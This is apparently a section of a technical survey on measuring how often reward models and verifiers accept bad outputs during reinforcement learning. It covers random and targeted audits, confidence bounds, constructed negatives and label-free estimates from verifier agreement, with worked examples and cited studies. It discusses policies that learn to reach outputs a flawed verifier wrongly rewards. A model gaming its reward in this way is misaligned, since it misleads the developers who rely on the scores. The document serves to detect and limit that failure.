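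In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and Gangadharan (2026) degraded an exact verifier in seven ways, such as adding noise to answer extraction or replacing the verifier with a language model judge, and trained policies against each version. They report that an audit of the verifier's errors, together with a short pilot run to see how often the reward reaches its maximum, predicted which type of failure would follow. This is consistent with the finding that the initial F is a poor guide, because their audit considers the direction of the errors and which outputs the verifier would select. Errors that favoured bad outputs appeared to do more damage than errors in the other direction, but the estimate was too uncertain to establish by how much. Such an audit needs either a trusted verifier for comparison or people who can label the outputs that the reward model accepts.

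## Supplying the missing negative examples

An unlabelled pool of policy outputs contains bad ones that nobody has identified. A developer can pay people to find some of them, construct artificial ones, or try to infer a reward model's errors from its disagreements with other verifiers. Methods that need less human labelling depend more on assumptions to estimate the false positive rate F.

### Auditing a random sample

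In the running example, the reward model accepts 5,000 of the policy's 10,000 outputs. Suppose an expert checks 200 of the accepted outputs, chosen at random, and finds that 20 are bad. About 10% of all accepted outputs are then bad, which makes about 500 false positives. These labels estimate the false discovery rate without any assumption about the share of good outputs q. They don't yet give F, which also depends on how many bad outputs the reward model rejected:

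F = 500 / (500 + rejected bad outputs)

If all 5,000 rejected outputs are bad, F is 9%. If all of them are good, F is 100%.

The known positives can be used to estimate how many outputs in the pool are bad. If the true positive rate T measured on them is 0.95, the 4,500 good outputs among the accepted ones are 95% of all good outputs. The pool then has 4,737 good outputs and 5,263 bad ones, and F is 500/5,263, or 9.5%. Alternatively, the expert can check 200 rejected outputs. If 190 are bad, the reward model rejected about 4,750 bad outputs, and F is 500/5,250, which is also 9.5%.

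The second audit doubles the labelling, but the estimate of F no longer depends on whether the known positives are a fair sample. That dependence hardly matters here, because F would still be only 11.4% if T in the pool were 0.80. It matters more for a strong policy. If the reward model accepts 8,600 of 10,000 outputs and 2% of the accepted outputs are bad, F is 15% with T = 0.95 and 27% with T = 0.90.

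In the running example, sampling error is larger than either correction. With 20 bad outputs in a sample of 200, the 95% confidence interval for the false discovery rate runs from about 6% to 15%, so F lies between about 6% and 14%. Halving the width of the interval requires four times as many labels. At ten minutes per check, the two audits of 200 outputs each take 67 hours in total.

The labels also have to be right. If the expert wrongly marks 2% of good outputs as bad, the audit will give an F of nearly 2% even for a reward model that never accepts a bad output.

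### When the audit finds no false positives

Suppose the developer raises the threshold, and an audit that includes 300 bad outputs finds that the reward model rejected all of them. F may still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of seeing no false positive among 300 bad outputs would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%. In general, if the reward model accepts none of n randomly chosen bad outputs, then with 95% confidence

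F ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The table gives this upper limit, and the corresponding limits when the reward model accepts a few of the bad outputs.

| Bad outputs checked | None accepted | 1 accepted | 3 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.26% |

The number of bad outputs the expert finds matters, not the total number checked. In the running example, slightly more than half the pool is bad, so finding 300 bad outputs takes about 570 checks. If 90% of the outputs were good, it would take about 3,000.

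Checking 300 accepted outputs and finding none bad limits the false discovery rate to 1%, but the false positive rate F can be higher. If a policy produces 9,000 good outputs and 1,000 bad ones, and the true positive rate T is 0.95, a false discovery rate of 1% allows 86 false positives, or an F of 8.6%.

The limit also assumes that the developer fixed the reward model, the threshold and the size of the audit beforehand. A developer who discards every audit that finds a false positive and starts again has a 14% chance of a clean result within three attempts, even if F is 1%. Retraining the reward model on the outputs it wrongly accepted and then testing it on the same 300 outputs is worse, because the model may have memorised them. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that stays valid however often the developer looks at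 the results. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones, but the developer can stop the audit at any time.

### Replacing or reusing the expert

A stronger model can do the checking at far lower cost. *ContextRL* (2026), for example, adds a stronger reward model to training in which the usual reward compares a response's final answer with the correct one. The added model receives extra context and can also reject a response for faulty reasoning. In one pass through the training questions, the policy wrote about 230,000 responses. The reward model judged 118,000 of them bad, including 20,600 whose final answer matched the correct one.

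The paper reports this as 8.9% of all responses. It is 17% of the bad responses, which is F for the answer comparison if the stronger model is always right. If the stronger model wrongly rejected some sound responses, they are included in the 20,600, and finding out how many would require human labels.

An audit can also help to evaluate later outputs. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) use a small set with human labels to estimate a judge's two error rates, then correct the judge's verdicts on a much larger set. The small set must contain both good and bad outputs. (In *Boundedly Bad Judges*, a "positive" is a failure, so its false positive is a good response that the judge marks as a failure.) In the notation used here, the correction is

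q = (A − F) / (T − F)

Suppose further training raises the acceptance rate A from 0.50 to 0.60. If T stays at 0.95 and F at 0.095, q has risen from 47% to 59%. But if training has also raised F to 0.30, q is 46%, and the policy hasn't improved.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* concludes that a judge's error rates on one agent cannot in general be applied to another. It recommends correcting a result only if the labelled data cover the new agent's behaviour, and otherwise reporting a range. The protocol has not yet been tested on real agents with live judges.

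The same problem affects public benchmarks, which already include labelled failures. VerifyBench contains equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses to questions with reference answers. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) cites an accuracy of 66.95% for a rule-based verifier on the easier part of VerifyBench. Because half the responses are correct, F and the false negative rate 1 − T must add up to 66.1%. Accuracy doesn't show how much of this total is F, although the verifier failed mainly on correct answers written in a different form. The study also found high error rates for language model judges that weren't given the reference answer. An F measured with reference answers would therefore be misleading for a task that has none.

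### Asking people about the highest-scoring outputs

Random audits spend many labels on outputs whose quality the reward model already judges correctly. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, instead asked people about the states most likely to mislead the policy. A state here is a camera image of a robot at work. The user supplied 80 images of a completed task, and the procedure then had four steps:

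1. Train a classifier to predict whether an image shows success.
2. Train the policy, using the logarithm of the predicted probability of success as the reward.
3. At fixed intervals, show a person the image with the highest predicted probability since the last question, and ask whether the task is complete.
4. Use the answer to update the classifier, and continue training the policy.

The reason for the third step is that only a state the classifier calls a success can be a false positive, and the policy learns to reach such states. Singh and colleagues also tried asking about the states where the classifier was least certain, a common rule in active learning, but this didn't work very well.

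They compared four versions on a real robot arm. Two used human answers to the questions during training, and two did not. In each pair, one version also treated all states the policy visited as negatives, as the discriminators trained on demonstrations do. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Number of questions | Questions and policy negatives | Questions only | Policy negatives only | Neither |
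|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Placing a book on a shelf | 75 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The questions covered fewer than one state in 200, so the gains were large for the amount of labelling. The best version already treated every policy state as a negative, so only a "yes" from the person added an example. Its benefit therefore came from extra positives rather than negatives, and these offset the tendency of such classifiers to penalise a policy's successes. The questions-only version used both kinds of answer and at least partly solved two tasks, while the plain classifier solved none. Singh and colleagues measured the robot's success rather than F.

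Labels that people give to the highest-scoring outputs can't estimate F directly, because such outputs aren't typical. The solution is to choose outputs with known probabilities and weight each label by 1 divided by its output's probability. If π is the probability that an output enters the audit, then

estimated F = (sum of 1/π over accepted bad outputs) / (sum of 1/π over all bad outputs)

where both sums run over the labelled outputs. The table applies this to the running example, with extra labels for the 500 highest-scoring outputs.

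| Group | Outputs | Labelled | Found bad | Weight, 1/π | Estimated bad outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, highest scores | 500 | 200 | 80 | 2.5 | 200 |
| Accepted, other | 4,500 | 90 | 6 | 50 | 300 |
| Rejected | 5,000 | 100 | 95 | 50 | 4,750 |

The reward model accepted 86 of the 181 bad outputs found, so the unweighted estimate of F is 48%. The weighted estimate is 500/5,250, or 9.5%. This audit finds 86 false positives that the developer can use for training, while a random audit of 290 accepted outputs would find about 29. However, the random audit would estimate F more precisely, because each of the six bad outputs in the middle row counts as fifty in the weighted estimate.

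If the developer labels only the highest-scoring outputs, all others have π = 0, so no weighting of the labeled outputs can represent them. Singh and colleagues' labels have this limitation. A developer who wants both better training data and an estimate of F therefore has to reserve some labels for a random sample.

### Selective checks of language model judges

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) studies which answers to label in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem for language model judges that compare two responses. Like PUAudit, its method starts from verdicts that people have confirmed and represents each verdict with a reward model's encoder. But it also keeps asking people about more verdicts, which PUAudit does not do, so it collects verdicts that the judge got wrong as well.

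AURA trains a small network to estimate the probability that each verdict agrees with human preference. It adjusts this estimate using similar verdicts and those people have checked, then selects new verdicts for human review. A verdict's selection score is higher if its estimate is close to 0.5, if it could strongly influence the network, if it differs from those already checked, or if trusted verdicts strongly support it.

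The researchers tested AURA on comparisons from MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two collections of human preferences between chatbot answers. On coding questions, GPT-5.4 agreed with people on 63.9% of 2,949 comparisons. AURA raised agreement to 67.2% using about 101 human labels, while four standard classifiers with 590 labels each lowered it to between 59.5% and 63.2%. AURA's improvement is a net gain of about 97 correct verdicts, roughly the number of comparisons that people labeled for it. AURA helped a small Qwen judge much more, raising agreement from 53.7% to 77.7% of 8,884 comparisons with 279 labels, although results varied by almost ten percentage points between runs.

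AURA always selects the verdicts with the highest selection scores for human review, so the labels can't be reweighted to estimate how often the judge is wrong. Selecting the same number of verdicts at random could give a developer a valid estimate, and the paper's comparison suggests that accuracy would be only slightly lower. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, accuracy on coding questions rose from 63.55% to 66.88% with targeted selection and to 66.35% with random selection. When the researchers left the encoder untrained, random selection did better than targeted selection.

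As with PUAudit, the reported accuracy doesn't determine F, which here is the share of the judge's mistakes that AURA keeps.

### Constructing failures

A developer can also turn good outputs into bad ones by changing a number in a solution, deleting a step from a proof, or attaching an answer to the wrong question. This takes almost no effort per example, and a thousand positives can yield several thousand negatives. Fanconi and colleagues' discriminators ranked solutions better after training on expert solutions with altered symbols.

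Near misses are usually more useful negative examples than obvious failures. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) trained robots to insert parts such as memory modules, with a separate image classifier for each task as the reward. Before policy training, an operator moved the robot by remote control and held down a button whenever the part was in place. This produced about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images per task. The operator deliberately included states that looked almost right, with the part not fully inserted, seated at an angle, or touching the wrong slot. The robot received a reward of 1 when the classifier's output exceeded 0.85, and 0 otherwise.

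Johannsmeier and Narang write that these difficult negatives reduce false positives during training, but they report no measured F and no comparison with training that omits them. A test on the same kind of images wouldn't support the 3/n limit. Successive images from one movement are nearly identical, so 3,000 of them contain much less information than 3,000 independent failures. The classifier also stays fixed during policy training, so the policy could find a failure the operator didn't think of.

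F on constructed failures can differ greatly from F on the policy's own failures, even if the reward model treats each kind of mistake consistently. Suppose the developer constructs negatives by changing numbers, and the policy makes three kinds of mistake.

| Kind of mistake | Share of constructed failures | Share of policy's failures | Accepted by the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 100% | 60% | 2% |
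| Wrong method | 0% | 30% | 11% |
| Misread question | 0% | 10% | 50% |

F is 2% on the constructed failures and 9.5% on the policy's own, so the constructed set understates F for this policy. A set made up entirely of near misses would overstate F for a policy whose failures are mostly obvious.

If the developer constructed all three kinds, weighting them by their shares among the policy's failures would give the right F. Estimating those shares requires a sample of the policy's failures, but it can be smaller than the sample an audit would need to measure a low F directly. The weighting also assumes that the reward model accepts a constructed mistake as often as a natural one of the same kind. That may not be true, because an altered number often contradicts the next line of the solution, while a policy that makes the same mistake carries it through the rest of its work.

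Training on constructed failures can make this difference worse, since a reward model can learn to recognise the traces of editing. It would then reject nearly all new constructed failures but might still accept the policy's own failures. Some edits also leave an output good, for example by deleting a redundant step, so edited outputs need to be checked before they count as negatives. A high acceptance rate on valid constructed failures reveals a weakness in the reward model, but a low rate gives little evidence about kinds of failure that the set doesn't contain.

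### Inferring errors from agreement between verifiers

With at least three verifiers, the developer can estimate F without any labels if the verifiers' errors are independent given correctness. This means that, among good outputs, knowing whether one verifier accepts an output doesn't help predict whether another does, and the same is true among bad outputs. Any correlation between the verifiers' decisions across all outputs must then come from differences in the outputs' quality.

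Let C_ij be the probability that verifiers i and j both accept an output, minus the product of their acceptance rates. Under independence,

C_ij = q(1 − q)(T_i − F_i)(T_j − F_j)

The three pairs give three such equations. A similar measure for all three verifiers, the average product of their deviations from their acceptance rates, supplies another:

M = q(1 − q)(1 − 2q)(T_1 − F_1)(T_2 − F_2)(T_3 − F_3)

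These four equations determine q and the three differences T − F, provided most of the verifiers are better than random. Without this condition, swapping the labels "good" and "bad" would fit the data equally well. Each false positive rate is then F = A − q(T − F).

Suppose three verifiers each accept half of the pool, any two both accept 38.5%, and all three accept 34.8%. Then C is 0.135 for each pair and M is 0.020. Solving gives q = 0.4 and T − F = 0.75, so the developer obtains T = 0.95 and F = 0.20 using only unlabelled outputs.

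Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger developed this approach in 2015, and *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses it to choose the best of many responses from a language model. (The paper's printed formula for 1 − F contains an inverted ratio, which would give an F of 0.05 in this example.) *FUSE* assumes independence only within each group of three verifiers, but even this assumption often fails for language models. On data with up to 33 verifiers, the 2015 method did worse in seven of ten settings than simply averaging the scores.

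FUSE therefore looks for thresholds that make the verifiers' errors more independent. Under independence, the ratio M/C_12 equals (1 − 2q)(T_3 − F_3), which depends on the third verifier but not on the other two. FUSE computes this ratio for many pairs and chooses the thresholds at which the ratio varies least. It then estimates each verifier's error rates and uses them to estimate the probability that each response is correct. Finally, it fits a weighted combination of the original scores to those probabilities.

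The table gives the share of questions for which each method chose a correct response. WEAVER is a competing method that used correct labels for 5% of the questions.

| Questions and model writing the responses | Random response | Average score | WEAVER | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science), Llama 3.3 70B | 42.3% | 57.6% | 64.1% | 64.4% |
| MATH-500, Llama 3.1 8B | 49.9% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 83.9% |
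| GPQA (science), Llama 3.1 8B | 28.3% | 37.8% | 47.1% | 40.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3 Pro | 52.1% | 51.4% | 51.2% | 54.3% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, Qwen3-30B | 53.3% | 63.8% | 62.1% | 63.8% |

Across the ten settings with Llama models, FUSE did better than WEAVER in five and worse in five, which is a good result for a method without labels. On the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it gained only about two percentage points over choosing a response at random, even though the researchers had removed every question with no correct response. These results show that the estimates help in choosing a response. Lee and colleagues didn't report how close the estimated error rates were to the true ones, and a method can choose well with inaccurate estimates if it ranks the responses correctly.

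### What shared errors do to the estimate

Shared errors can make the estimated F much too low. Suppose T, F and q are unchanged, but all three verifiers accept the same tenth of bad outputs, as in the earlier ensemble example. Any two verifiers now both accept 42.8% of the pool, and all three accept 40.4%. Solving the equations gives the following estimates.

| | True value | Estimate from agreement |
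|---|---|---|
| Share of good outputs, q | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| True positive rate, T | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| False positive rate, F | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The calculation counts the bad outputs that every verifier accepts as good. These make up 6% of the pool, so it overstates q by 6 percentage points, and the estimated F covers only the mistakes that the verifiers make separately. More unlabelled data wouldn't help, because three independent verifiers with the estimated error rates would produce exactly the same verdicts.

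The known positives don't reveal the problem either, since the estimated T is almost right. FUSE's check would also miss it, because all pairs in this example have the same ratio M/C. Large variation in this ratio proves that the errors are dependent, but they can also be dependent when the ratio varies little.

Errors in real panels of judges overlap considerably. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language model judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item.

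*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) avoids the independence assumption by keeping every set of error rates that is logically consistent with the verdicts, including those with correlated errors. In the example, both F = 0.11 and F = 0.20 remain possible, so the method is sound but can't distinguish between them.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find shared mistakes. A few labels may be enough if the developer chooses the right outputs to label. In the example, 15% of the outputs that all three verifiers accept are bad, whereas the independent model predicts about 0.2%. An expert who checks 20 of these outputs, chosen at random, has a 96% chance of finding at least one bad one. Finding one would show that the independent model is probably wrong, but measuring F would take a larger audit.
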